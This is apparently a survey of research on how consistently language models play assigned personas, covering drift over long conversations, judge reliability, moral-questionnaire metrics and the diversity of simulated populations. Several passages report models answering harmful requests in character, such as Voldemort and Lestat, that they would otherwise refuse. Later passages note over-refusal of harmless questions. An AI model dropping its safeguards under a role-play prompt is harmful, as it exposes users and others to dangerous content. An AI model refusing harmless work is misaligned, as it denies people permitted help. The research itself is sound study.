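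No system matched people's internal consistency, but five of the eight contradicted themselves less often than people did. They lost points because they evaded questions or gave irrelevant answers. Evasion also lowers the contradiction rate, since an evasive turn counts as free of contradiction. Dividing contradictions by substantive answers roughly corrects for this and gives a rate of about 7% for people, 4% for Nemotron, 3% for DeepPersona and 20% for Consistent LLM. The better systems therefore do seem to avoid contradictions, and their weakness is that they reveal less about themselves than a person would.

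*PICON* also checks claims against the web. Character.ai scored higher than people on this measure (0.71 against 0.66), although the web evidence refuted about a fifth of its claims on average, compared with 5% of people's. The score rewards making many checkable claims, and the Character.ai characters were real public figures, about whom much can be checked.

When the interviewer repeated the first ten questions in the same conversation, most systems did about as well as people. The systems could still see their earlier answers, and some people lost points for replies such as "I already answered that". But one character's birth year changed from 1999 to 1944. A new conversation is a harder test, because the system has to rely on the character's description. Costa and colleagues test something similar by repeating questionnaire items. *SPASM* (2026) describes a way to check consistency during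 a conversation without disturbing it. Before each turn, the researchers ask the model fixed questions in a separate copy of the conversation and measure how much the meaning of its answers differs from that of its first ones.

Kim and colleagues deliberately leave personality, values and style out of *PICON*, because a person can be sociable and still prefer to stay at home without contradiction. A character could therefore get a perfect score by remembering its age, job and family, even if its personality changed from one answer to the next.

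### One character in several tasks

In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) looked for such changes in five open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They assigned personas based on happiness, occupation, personality or political stance. Each persona answered a survey, wrote an essay and social media posts, replied to single questions, and had a short conversation with another model. The researchers repeated everything five times, scored the surveys in the usual way, and had GPT-4o label the traits in the other texts.

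Their measure of consistency is entropy, which shows how scattered the labels are:

entropy = −Σ P(x) log P(x) / log n,

where P(x) is the share of replies with label x and n is the number of possible labels. If all of a persona's replies sound happy, the entropy is 0. If nine in ten sound happy and the rest sad, it is 0.47, and an even split gives 1.

For the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, the average entropy was 0.07 for happiness personas, 0.23 for occupations, 0.27 for personalities and 0.40 for political stances. Across the models, consistency was highest in surveys, essays and posts. In single questions and conversations, models were not significantly more consistent on their assigned traits than on other traits. A persona that looks stable in a survey may therefore be much harder to detect in a chat.

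Much of this inconsistency probably comes from replies that don't express the trait being measured. A left-wing character has little reason to mention politics when someone asks about music, and Reusens and colleagues treat a neutral reply as if its label were random. Their entropy score is the same for a character who never mentions politics and one who is left-wing half the time and right-wing the other half. The score also doesn't depend on the direction of a trait, so a model that is always agreeable when playing an antagonistic character would get a perfect 0.

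For this reason, they also report which traits appeared. Models had trouble staying antagonistic or careless, and without other instructions they tended to be happy, agreeable, conscientious and open. Other traits that the description left out followed stereotypes. In Qwen 2.5 32B, sad characters were also more introverted, and every occupation except the economist came across as extraverted. Some of a character's apparent stability thus comes from the model's defaults and stereotypes, so a description that contradicts them is a better test of stability.

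### Drift over a hundred rounds

The conversations in that study contained only two replies from the character. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models over 102 rounds, each consisting of one user message and one reply. The models were small and large versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the spaceship computer HAL 9000 and Gaston, the vain hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*. As a baseline, each model also had the same conversations with no persona.

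There were two kinds of conversation. In the first, an interviewer asked about the character's life, with questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" In the second, the user made ordinary requests, such as asking for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. The researchers took these requests from real users' conversations with chatbots.

The researchers generated each 102-round conversation once, plus a second version with the questions in a different order, because running a new conversation for every test question would have required much more computation. They cut each conversation off at ten evenly spaced points (after 0, 11, 22 rounds and so on up to 102), added a test question at each point and recorded the model's reply. The test questions never became part of the conversation, so one could not influence the next. The researchers could therefore compare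 Gaston's answers to the same question at the start, in the middle and at the end.

A judge model rated how well the replies fitted the character's background and style, and whether they avoided remarks such as "As an AI". All three ratings fell as the conversations went on, and fell further when the user made ordinary requests. The researchers also used the interview method from *InCharacter* to measure the characters' Big Five traits. The traits moved away from the character's correct profile and towards those of the same model with no persona.

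A character could also fade by becoming confused or turning into a different character. To check for this, Luz de Araujo and colleagues searched for word patterns that distinguished persona replies from baseline replies. "Gaston" together with "fights" was typical of one persona, and "As an AI" was typical of the baseline. The persona patterns became rarer during the conversations, which confusion would explain, but the baseline patterns also became more common, which it would not. By the last round, the number of patterns that separated the two kinds of reply had fallen by 41%.

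Larger models drifted less, but even the largest declined significantly. Few users will reach 102 rounds, which is longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations. But drift can start much sooner. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that Kenneth Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds in 2024. They suggested that a model attends less to its opening instructions as the conversation grows. Drift may also occur because training rewards socially desirable replies, which pull a character towards politeness.

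Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that ordinary requests caused more drift from the persona than interviews did, even when the conversations contained the same amount of text, so length alone can't explain their results. The content of earlier replies probably matters too. After dozens of recipes and travel plans, another helpful answer is a natural continuation, whereas an interview keeps bringing up the persona.

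### The cost of playing a character

Models with a persona were worse at following instructions. One test, IFBench, contains requests with precise constraints, such as using at least four different coordinating conjunctions. In most rounds, models met fewer of these constraints when playing a character. They also gave worse answers to general requests, such as converting a decimal number to binary. Some loss may be unavoidable, since a character such as Gaston would probably lack the skills that some requests need.

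In the interview conversations, answers to general requests gradually improved until they were about as good as the baseline's. They improved because the models were giving up the character, not because they had learned to combine the two tasks. In the same way, a tutor that is supposed to teach by asking questions could start telling students the answers. Each answer might be correct, so a test of accuracy would miss the problem.

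The evidence from IFBench is stronger because a program checks whether answers meet the constraints. For general requests, a judge model chose the better of two answers, and its choices matched a human's only slightly more often than chance (κ = 0.12). The two answers were often equally good or bad.

Drift also affected safety. At the start, models in character were more likely than the baseline to answer harmful questions and to refuse harmless ones. As they lost the character, they refused harmful questions more often, moving towards the baseline in both kinds of conversation. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, at first answered a question about how to kill someone painfully, but refused it after 102 rounds of interview. After long interviews, models also refused harmless questions more often, including one about staging a massacre for a television programme.

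### Adopting a persona and acting on it

A character's actions can also fail to match its words from the start. Berczi and colleagues' four versions of Voldemort, for example, introduced themselves alike but gave different advice. To measure this, *Personascope* runs 30 tests on each persona and calculates two scores. *Persona-Adoption Depth* is higher if the model says it is the character, doesn't admit to role-playing and keeps up the claim when asked to step out of character. *Value Drift* is higher if the character answers harmful requests that the model would normally refuse, or gives more harmful answers to moral questions.

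Value Drift is unrelated to the gradual drift of a long conversation. It compares a character with the model's normal behaviour, and nearly all of it concerns changes towards harm. These are the scores for GPT-4.1 as Voldemort, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples from his life in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning tied to a special tag | 0.59 | 0.09 |
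| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt: be Voldemort and answer in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| System prompt: "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |

In the last two rows, the name alone was enough to make the model claim to be Voldemort, but the model acted much more like him when the prompt also included an instruction to answer in character. Three other wordings with such an instruction gave value drift of 0.56 to 0.66. A fidelity test made up mostly of questions to the character about itself would therefore miss much of the difference between the prompts in those two rows.

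Value Drift doesn't measure fidelity either. Voldemort is supposed to be cruel, so a higher score means a more faithful portrayal as well as a more dangerous one. Marie Curie scored near zero even when the model adopted her persona deeply, as expected for a harmless character. But a harmless portrayal with none of her values could also score near zero.

Berczi and colleagues found no case of high value drift with shallow adoption, which they describe as no behaviour change without identity adoption. Their sample limits that conclusion, because they gave nearly every model they tested a named character. A model like the insecure-code one of Betley and colleagues, which became harmful without being assigned a character, might show high drift with shallow adoption. Most of the scores also come from only eight samples per question. A second judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave almost the same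 adoption scores for four of the Voldemorts and a slightly lower value drift for the system prompt, 0.58 instead of 0.64.

### How well model judges recognise a character

Agreement between two judges doesn't show that either is right. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on cases with a known answer, each made up of a personality profile, such as high agreeableness, and a reply written to fit it. In the easy version, the judge also scores the reply against the opposite profile. In the hard version, it also scores two wrong pairings, each involving a different trait. The judge succeeds only if it scores the right pairing higher than every wrong one.

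GPT-5.4 succeeded in 97% of the easy cases but at most 46.6% of the hard ones. Selene Mini, a small model built for judging, succeeded in 74.4% of the easy cases and 23.7% of the hard ones. A judge that put the three hard pairings in random order would succeed a third of the time. Judges can do worse than this because they score on a five-point scale, and a tie counts as a failure. When pairings are compared two at a time and a tie counts as half a success, Selene Mini gets 66% on the hard cases and GPT-5.4 gets 79%, compared with 50% for guessing. So the judges recognise personality to some extent, but they often give a near miss the same score as the right answer.

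Some of the near misses may not be mistakes. A warm reply written for an agreeable character could also suit an extravert, although Li and colleagues count that pairing as wrong. They checked their test cases with people, but a perfect score is unrealistic because the traits overlap.

Li and colleagues propose asking a judge separately about how the character approaches the task, how it treats the other person, and its style, then averaging the probabilities that each aspect fits the profile. With this method, the older model Qwen 2.5 succeeded in 68.2% of the hard cases, well above GPT-5.4's rate. But averaged probabilities rarely tie, and when ties count as half a success, the two are nearly equal, at 81% and 79%. This suggests that the method's main advantage over a strong judge is a finer scale.

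Selene Mini was also the judge in the study by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, so the study's fidelity ratings call for some caution. The judge agreed exactly with a human on 64% of the ratings of conversations and came within one point on 94%. Random mistakes would make a decline harder to detect but would not usually create one. According to Li and colleagues, judges tend to overrate fluent replies that are out of character. If Selene Mini did this with the helpful, Assistant-like replies late in a conversation, the true decline would be larger than the reported one. The word patterns also support the decline, and they don't depend on a judge. Small differences between two models' fidelity scores are much less trustworthy, because they may reflect only the judge's opinion.

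### What role-play scores leave unknown about the Assistant

A convincing performance as Voldemort is little evidence about the model's Assistant, and a poor one is also hard to interpret. Claude 3 Haiku scored badly in *PersonaGym* largely because it refused to play the characters. In *Personascope*, Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely refused the questions about its identity but mostly kept speaking as the Assistant. With a Voldemort system prompt, its adoption depth was 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B. These results may reflect a firmly trained Assistant rather than an inability to imagine other characters. Persona-model collapse could also lower the score, so a low score alone is not evidence of collapse.

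Role-play tests also can't show how stable the Assistant persona is. In an experiment described in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), another model played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each kind of topic. The researchers tracked each model's internal activity along a direction that indicates how Assistant-like the model is. All three models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing. They moved well away from it when the user had emotional problems or wanted to discuss AI self-awareness, even though nobody had assigned them another role.

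A fidelity test compares a model's answers with a description of the character, and the Assistant may not have a complete description. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) recounts an argument by the blogger Nostalgebraist that developers never fully defined this character, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training. Researchers can still look for contradictions by repeating questions and varying the topic. But if the Assistant is blunt in one conversation and gentle in another, it may be unclear which behavior is out of character.

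## Moral questionnaires answered in character

Scoring persona fidelity requires knowing how the persona should answer. Costa and colleagues avoid this requirement by comparing a model's personas with one another and each persona with itself. They calculate two numbers from the same answers. *Susceptibility (S)* is how much the mean answers differ between personas. *Robustness (R)* is how consistent a persona's answers are when the same question is repeated.

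The 100 personas are short descriptions from a large public collection, such as an aspiring Urdu poet from India or a retired school principal in England. A model plays each persona in turn and answers each of the 30 scored items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire ten times, for a total of 100 × 30 × 10 = 30,000 requests per model. The temperature is 0.1, which leaves little randomness in the answers.

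### Calculating R and S

For persona p and question q, let μ(p,q) be the mean of the repeated ratings and σ(p,q) their standard deviation. R is the inverse of the average standard deviation:

σ̄ = average of σ(p,q) over all personas and questions

R = 1/σ̄.

For S, the researchers find how widely the persona means are spread on each question, then average over the questions:

τ(q) = √[ Σₚ (μ(p,q) − μ̄(q))² / N ]

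S = average of τ(q) over all questions,

where N is the number of personas and μ̄(q) is the average of their means. Here is an invented example with one question, two personas and three repetitions:

| | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona A | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 | 0.58 |
| Persona B | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

The average standard deviation is 0.29, so R is about 3.5. The two means are each 1.67 from their midpoint, so S is 1.67. If persona B had also answered 4, 4 and 5, R would have fallen to 1.7 and S to 0.

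Neither measure changes if a model rates everything one point higher, provided no rating would go past the end of the scale. This helps with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has no reversed items. But S changes if some *characters* lean towards high numbers more than others. The table shows average scores across the 15 models for three personas that Costa and colleagues picked out because they caused large shifts: a traditionalist who wants Christmas kept to December, a hardcore fan of the Turkish football club Galatasaray, and a statistician who is sceptical of certain data analysis methods.

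| Foundation | No persona | Traditionalist | Football fan | Statistician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm/Care | 4.11 | 4.20 | 4.12 | 2.91 |
| Fairness/Reciprocity | 4.41 | 3.61 | 4.66 | 3.51 |
| In-group/Loyalty | 2.53 | 3.96 | 4.74 | 1.63 |
| Authority/Respect | 2.55 | 4.58 | 3.18 | 1.64 |
| Purity/Sanctity | 1.95 | 4.40 | 3.03 | 1.02 |

The first two characters' scores make sense, since someone described as a traditionalist might well care about authority and purity, and a devoted fan about loyalty. The statistician's scores are harder to explain, because distrusting a statistical method is no reason to care less about cruelty. The word "skeptical" may have led the models to disagree with every item, which would lower all five scores. S counts this as a moral difference between characters, and only reversed items could show whether it is one.

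### Temperature and token probabilities

Because the model has to begin its answer with a digit, researchers who can see its token probabilities don't need to repeat the question. The probabilities of the six digits give the mean and standard deviation directly. They also show what would happen at any other temperature T, since

probability of digit n at temperature T = exp(zₙ/T) / Σₘ exp(zₘ/T),

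where zₙ is the score the model assigns to digit n before converting scores to probabilities. A temperature of 0.1 has the same effect as raising each ordinary probability (at T = 1) to the tenth power and rescaling so that they add up to 1. Suppose two models each hesitate between 3 and 4 on every question:

| | Probability of 4 at T = 1 | R at T = 1 | R at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.6 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
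| Model Y | 0.8 | 2.5 | about 1,000 |

A small difference in R at the ordinary temperature becomes more than a hundredfold difference at a temperature of 0.1. The mean ratings change little, from 3.6 to 3.98 for model X and from 3.8 to 4.0 for model Y, so S is much less sensitive to temperature.

Costa and colleagues found this pattern in the five OpenAI models for which they had probabilities. R fell steeply as the temperature rose, and S changed more moderately. The models ranked in the same order on R at every temperature from 0.3 to 1.3, but the gaps between them widened as the temperature fell, so the size of a gap in R means little without the temperature. OpenAI provides only the 20 most probable tokens, which sometimes leaves out a digit, but two ways of filling in the missing values changed R by less than 0.004. Direct sampling with 50 repetitions also agreed well with the calculated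 curves.

### Results for 15 models

These are the results at a temperature of 0.1, from repeated sampling:

| Model | R | Average standard deviation (1/R) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.009 | 0.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.0 | 0.011 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.7 | 0.036 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.069 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.078 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 12.3 | 0.081 | 0.72 |
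| GPT-4.1 Mini | 11.3 | 0.088 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.100 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 9.8 | 0.103 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.218 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.4 | 0.229 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.1 | 0.245 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.3 | 0.300 | 0.92 |
| Grok 4 | 3.3 | 0.302 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.306 | 0.70 |

R, which measures how repeatable a model's answers are, varies 33-fold across models, while S, which measures how sharply a model distinguishes its characters, varies only 1.6-fold. The two are almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03).

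The 33-fold range overstates how differently the models behave. DeepSeek V3 would get its score if, for nearly every combination of persona and question, one rating in ten were a point away from the other nine. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would get its score if 88 of 30,000 ratings were a point off in this way. Both models are fairly steady on a scale from 0 to 5. Taking the inverse also stretches the differences among the steadiest models. The standard deviation across models is 152% of the mean for R, 75% for 1/R and 13% for S, so R varies more than S in either form.

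Grouping the models by developer accounts for 96% of the variation in log R. For S, the figure is 54%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), and Costa and colleagues conclude that S shows no clear dependence on the developer. However, the test could easily have missed a real effect. There were only 15 models from six developers, five of which contributed just two models each, and grouping the models at random would account for about 36% of the variation on average.

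The scores for separate foundations hint at a similarity between the two Llama models, which have the two lowest values of S on both Harm/Care and Fairness/Reciprocity. S on Harm/Care also ranges from 0.32 to 0.82 across the models, so averaging over the whole questionnaire hides some differences.

If a model failed to give a valid rating for even one question as a given persona, the researchers dropped that persona from that model's results, so the results don't all cover exactly the same personas. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has the highest S, also had by far the most answers that the researchers couldn't parse at the first attempt, often because it opened with a phrase such as "As a...". There is no evidence that this raised its score, but it is a reason to give its lead little weight.

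### Pre-training or post-training

Costa and colleagues suggest that post-training mainly determines R, because R differs a lot between developers and doesn't depend on model size. They attribute S mainly to pre-training, because S is similar across models and developers train on much the same kinds of text. They conjecture that Claude's high R comes from Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises its own answers against written principles. The method may give Claude practice in reasoning about how people with different values would respond.

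The study can't separate these influences because it includes no models that had only been pre-trained. Developers differ in their pre-training data, model designs and post-training, so any of these could explain a difference between developers. Similar values of S could also come from similar post-training. A proper test would start from one pre-trained model, vary the post-training, and measure R and S each time.

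For R, several before-and-after comparisons support the proposed explanation. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave the Big Five Inventory to six small pre-trained models and their instruction-tuned versions, with no character assigned. The tuned models' answers varied about 40% less. If that applied to the standard deviations here, it would multiply R by about 1.7, which is in the right direction but far short of a 33-fold range. (Their measure of variation also included changes of prompt and temperature.)

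Different kinds of post-training can also have very different effects on the same model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, whose developer publishes checkpoints from each stage of training. Two versions that learned from example answers, then from preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning kept 38% and 34% of the pre-trained model's diversity of meaning. Versions that went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%. These figures describe variety in essays and solutions, which is not the same as variation in a rating.

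The evidence about S is more mixed. Some of it favours pre-training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions of internal activity that correspond to being evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous. They did this by comparing the model's activity when it wrote about a character with the trait and a character without it. Some of these directions appeared within the first 0.22% of Olmo 3's pre-training, and adding them to the activity of the fully trained chat model still shifted its answers towards the trait.

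A model may therefore learn very early what distinguishes an evil character from a harmless one. But S depends on how strongly the model *expresses* such differences, and in the same experiments the evil and sycophantic directions had less effect when the model was trained on preferences. Later training can therefore change how much a direction from pre-training affects the answers.

Further training can change how well a model adopts a perspective. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. At first, the models could argue for either side when told to. As training went on, they increasingly chose the favoured side's answer whichever side they had to represent. Two characters who always give the same answer contribute nothing to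 S, so this kind of training should lower S. In most of the failures, the model also could not recognise which answer belonged to which side, and training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability.

That training was deliberately one-sided, and Dierking and colleagues don't present it as representative of commercial models. Ordinary post-training seems to have a milder effect of the same kind. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 on tasks such as predicting a person's next survey answer from their earlier ones. The tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in seven. On a more sensitive measure based on the probability of the right answer, Gemma and Qwen became worse in every comparison and Llama in fewer than half, so the damage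 may depend on the developer's method.

Post-training can also help. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, found that models trained on human feedback were easier to steer towards a persona's views, though they presented a narrower range of those views. In *PerMix-RLVR*, Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended on the form of training. They trained copies of one model on mathematics problems and then tested role-play with *PersonaGym*. The original model scored 3.19 for consistency with the persona. A copy that learned from worked answers scored 2.53, and a copy rewarded for correct answers scored 3.06. A third copy, which got the same rewards but had to solve the problems while playing various characters, scored 3.41.

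None of these studies measures S itself, since a model could predict people's answers badly and still give very different answers for different people. But they give good reason to think that later training substantially changes how a model responds to personas, and Costa and Vicente have since found that fine-tuning changes both S and R. Post-training is plausibly the main influence on R. For S, pre-training probably supplies the model's knowledge of what different people are like, and post-training affects how much of that knowledge shows in its answers.

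### A coherent character or a confident digit

By definition, R is high when a model puts nearly all its probability on one rating. This could happen because the model clearly represents what the tour guide or the poet would say, or because post-training has made it confident about almost everything it writes.

The second effect is real. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, estimated how many next tokens a model is effectively choosing between. Post-training typically reduced this number by a factor of two to five, and at the start of a reply, where Costa and colleagues read the rating, it could fall from 12 to 1.2. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that five chat models were also much less certain of the next token in the user's turns than in their own. An in-character rating appears in the Assistant's turn whoever the character is, so the model may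 be similarly certain of that rating.

A model can become more confident without becoming more accurate about the person it plays. In one test by Sorensen and colleagues, the model predicted how an individual had answered the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. Tuning changed Gemma's accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but the typical (geometric mean) probability it gave to the person's real answer fell from about 22% to 2%. The tuned model was wrong about as often as before, but far more confident in its wrong answers. A model like this could get a high R while portraying the person inaccurately.

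S rules out the simplest version of this problem. A model that always answered 3 would have an S of zero, whereas the Claude models have an S of 0.75, close to the average of 0.78. Their answers are steady and differ between characters, but the differences could still be wrong. A model could pick a random rating for each persona on each question and always repeat it. Its R would be infinite and its S would be about 1.7, higher than for any of the 15 models, but its characters would make no sense. The traditionalist and the football fan show that real models do better than this, but neither R nor S measures how much better.

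R also doesn't measure the effect of wording, because every repetition uses the same prompt. Tosato and colleagues found that rewording or reordering the items can change a model's ratings even at a temperature of zero. To test for a coherent character, researchers could ask the Himalayan tour guide the question about children and respect for authority in several wordings, some of them reversed, and describe the guide differently each time. If the guide's view stayed the same, the model would be doing more than favouring one digit in response to one particular prompt.

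## Diversity across simulated populations

S measures how much a model's characters differ from one another, but not whether they differ as much as people do, or in the same ways. This matters when researchers replace survey respondents with hundreds of personas, because each persona may fit its description even if the group as a whole doesn't resemble any real population.

Suppose half the people in a town are introverts and half are extraverts. On a five-point scale of sociability the introverts average 2 and the extraverts 4, and the scores within each half have a standard deviation of 0.8. The variance of the whole town has two parts:

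total variance = variance between the group averages + average variance within the groups.

Here the variance is 1 + 0.64 = 1.64. A model that gives every introvert a 2 and every extravert a 4 fits each description well, but its variance is only 1. If it gives them 1.7 and 4.3 instead, its variance is about right (1.69), but the simulated town still contains only two kinds of people. Checking each persona separately or checking the overall variance would miss this problem.

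### Comparing 1,144 personas with 2,058 people

Xiao and colleagues designed their study of population homogenization to catch such failures. They built personas from 26 attributes, including age, country, occupation, political views, hobbies and a low, neutral or high level of each Big Five trait. They sampled 2,000 combinations and removed 856 that were incomplete or contradictory, such as a five-year-old accountant, but kept any that were unusual yet possible.

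Eight models played the remaining 1,144 personas. Four were general-purpose models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, and four were role-play models. As each persona, a model answered the 44-item Big Five Inventory, judged 131 moral scenarios and wrote three self-introductions. The researchers compared the inventory answers with those of 2,058 Americans from the public dataset Twin-2K-500, but they had no human answers for the other two tasks.

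Each respondent's 44 ratings can be treated as a point in 44-dimensional space. Two respondents whose ratings differ by 1 on four items and match on the rest are √4 = 2 apart. The researchers describe the cloud of points with three measures.

*Coverage* is the share of the human range that the personas reach. Around each person, draw a sphere that extends to that person's k-th nearest neighbour among the other people. Then

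coverage = (people whose sphere contains at least one persona) / (all people).

*Uniformity* is how evenly the personas spread over the region they occupy. The Hopkins statistic measures it by comparing randomly chosen personas with an equal number of random locations in that region:

H = P / (P + G),

where P is the sum of the distances from the random locations to the nearest persona, and G is the sum of the distances from the chosen personas to their nearest fellow persona. When personas sit in tight clumps, their neighbours are close and most random locations are far from anyone. If P is 300 and G is 100, for example, H is 0.75. An irregular, random-looking spread gives about 0.5, and a regular grid gives a value closer to 0.

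*Complexity* is the number of independent ways in which similar respondents differ, which the researchers estimate with the local intrinsic dimension. If r₁ to rₖ are the distances from a point to its k nearest neighbours, in order, then

dimension = −1 / [average of ln(rᵢ/rₖ) for i = 1 to k − 1].

In a space with many dimensions, a point's nearest neighbours tend to be at similar distances from it. Neighbours at distances of 8, 9 and 10 give an estimated dimension of 6.1, while neighbours at 3, 6 and 10 give 1.2, close to a line's dimension of 1.

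These are the personality results. The last two columns, explained in the next part, show how well the personas fitted their assigned traits and how far apart the high and low groups were.

| | Coverage | Hopkins statistic | Dimension | Fidelity (ρ) | Trait gap (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
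| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

No single measure is enough to judge how diverse a simulated population is. Qwen3-4B has the best coverage, but its dimension is about half that of people. Even a thin line winding through the human cloud can have high coverage, and in an illustration by Xiao and colleagues, such a line touches 89% of the human neighbourhoods. MiniMax-M2-Her has the highest dimension and a Hopkins statistic close to the human one, but it reaches only 6% of the human neighbourhoods. Much of its variety may be noise, since only 17% of the variation in the language of its self-introductions came from differences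 between personas, and the rest came from differences between introductions by the same persona.

The human figures are imperfect targets. People score 1.00 on coverage automatically, because the formula compares them with themselves. If the spheres extended to the fifth-nearest neighbour, a fresh sample of 1,144 people from the same population would cover about 89%, so Qwen3-4B's 80% would be closer to human coverage than it first appears. People also answered each item only once, sometimes carelessly, which adds noise and raises their dimension. Still, most of the gaps between the models and people are too large for these effects to explain. Raising the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 increased coverage and dimension only slightly.

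### Faithful personas with exaggerated traits

Xiao and colleagues measure fidelity with a rank correlation, ρ, between a persona's assigned trait level and its questionnaire score. They measure the gap between the high and low groups with Cohen's d:

d = (average of the high group − average of the low group) / standard deviation within the groups.

All five models with a fidelity above 0.9 had a gap of at least 7.7. The researchers note that psychologists would call a d of 2 "huge". But that standard comes from comparing groups such as men and women, whose scores overlap a great deal, whereas these personas were high or low on the trait by definition. If people's scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds differ by a d of about 4.1, which is still far smaller than the gaps in these five models.

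The large gap also means that the personas within each group are very alike. Two averages on a scale from 1 to 5 can differ by at most 4 points, so a trait with a d of 13.7 has a standard deviation within the groups of at most 0.3. Highly extraverted personas all get nearly the same extraversion score. The model has exaggerated the difference between groups and removed most of the difference within them, as in the imaginary town.

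Some of this clustering comes from the descriptions. Three levels on each of five traits allow only 243 combinations, while people vary continuously, so a model that follows its instructions closely will tend to produce a clustered population.

The pattern is mainly a trade-off between fidelity and realistic trait gaps, although Xiao and colleagues call it one between fidelity and diversity. Qwen3-32B, the most faithful model, has the second-highest coverage, and MiniMax-M2-Her, the least faithful, has the lowest. High fidelity also doesn't require exaggerated trait gaps. People sorted into thirds by their own scores would have a ρ of about 0.94, the same as Qwen3-32B, but a gap less than a third as large.

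### How the task changes the result

CoSER-Llama-8B has the most clustered personalities of any model. It used only the ratings 1, 3 and 5, and 84% of its answers were 3. On the moral scenarios, however, it had the highest dimension of all, 45.3. The researchers also calculate how many answer options a population effectively uses on an item:

effective options = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₅²),

where p₁ to p₅ are the shares of personas that choose each option. CoSER-Llama-8B averaged 1.4 on the personality items and 4.3 out of a possible 5 on the moral ones. Qwen3-4B went the other way, from 3.0 to 1.2, and its personas gave unanimous ratings on 17 of the 131 moral scenarios. A single test of diversity would therefore rank these two models very differently depending on its subject.

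It is less clear which of them gave the more human moral answers. A model that picked ratings at random would use almost all five options, and without human answers we don't know how much disagreement to expect. In every model, a persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in moral ratings. The prompt may have weakened the effect of ideology by telling each persona to judge as "an impartial, third-person observer", which gives conservatives and liberals some reason to agree. Repeating the questions, as Costa and colleagues do to calculate R, would show how much of the remaining variance is random.

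In the self-introductions, personas usually mentioned their gender (89%) and country (86%) but rarely their age (30%) or social class (23%). Real people might also leave out their class when they meet someone, so an omission doesn't show that the model ignored the attribute. A stronger sign of homogenization is that 20.5% of CoSER-Llama-8B's introductions opened with the same template once names and numbers were removed.

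### Training models to play characters

Three of the role-play models were trained from general-purpose models that were also in the study, so Xiao and colleagues could compare each with its starting point. CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on literary characters, had a personality coverage of 0.16, down from 0.47, and its fidelity was lower too. CoSER-Qwen-32B, which the researchers trained themselves from Qwen3-32B, had a coverage of 0.56, down from 0.64. HER-32B also started from Qwen3-32B, but its developers added reinforcement learning after similar training. Its dimension was higher (6.8), but its coverage was only 0.38.

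Training on characters therefore made the simulated populations less diverse in both the Llama and Qwen families, at least on the questionnaire. A model that answers 3 to most items may have lost more of its ability to answer questionnaires than of its ability to imagine people, since novels contain few rating scales. The moral results fit this explanation because CoSER-Llama-8B used more of the scale there than Llama 3.1 did. Two model families are too few to show that role-play training generally reduces diversity.

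### Pre-trained and instruction-tuned models

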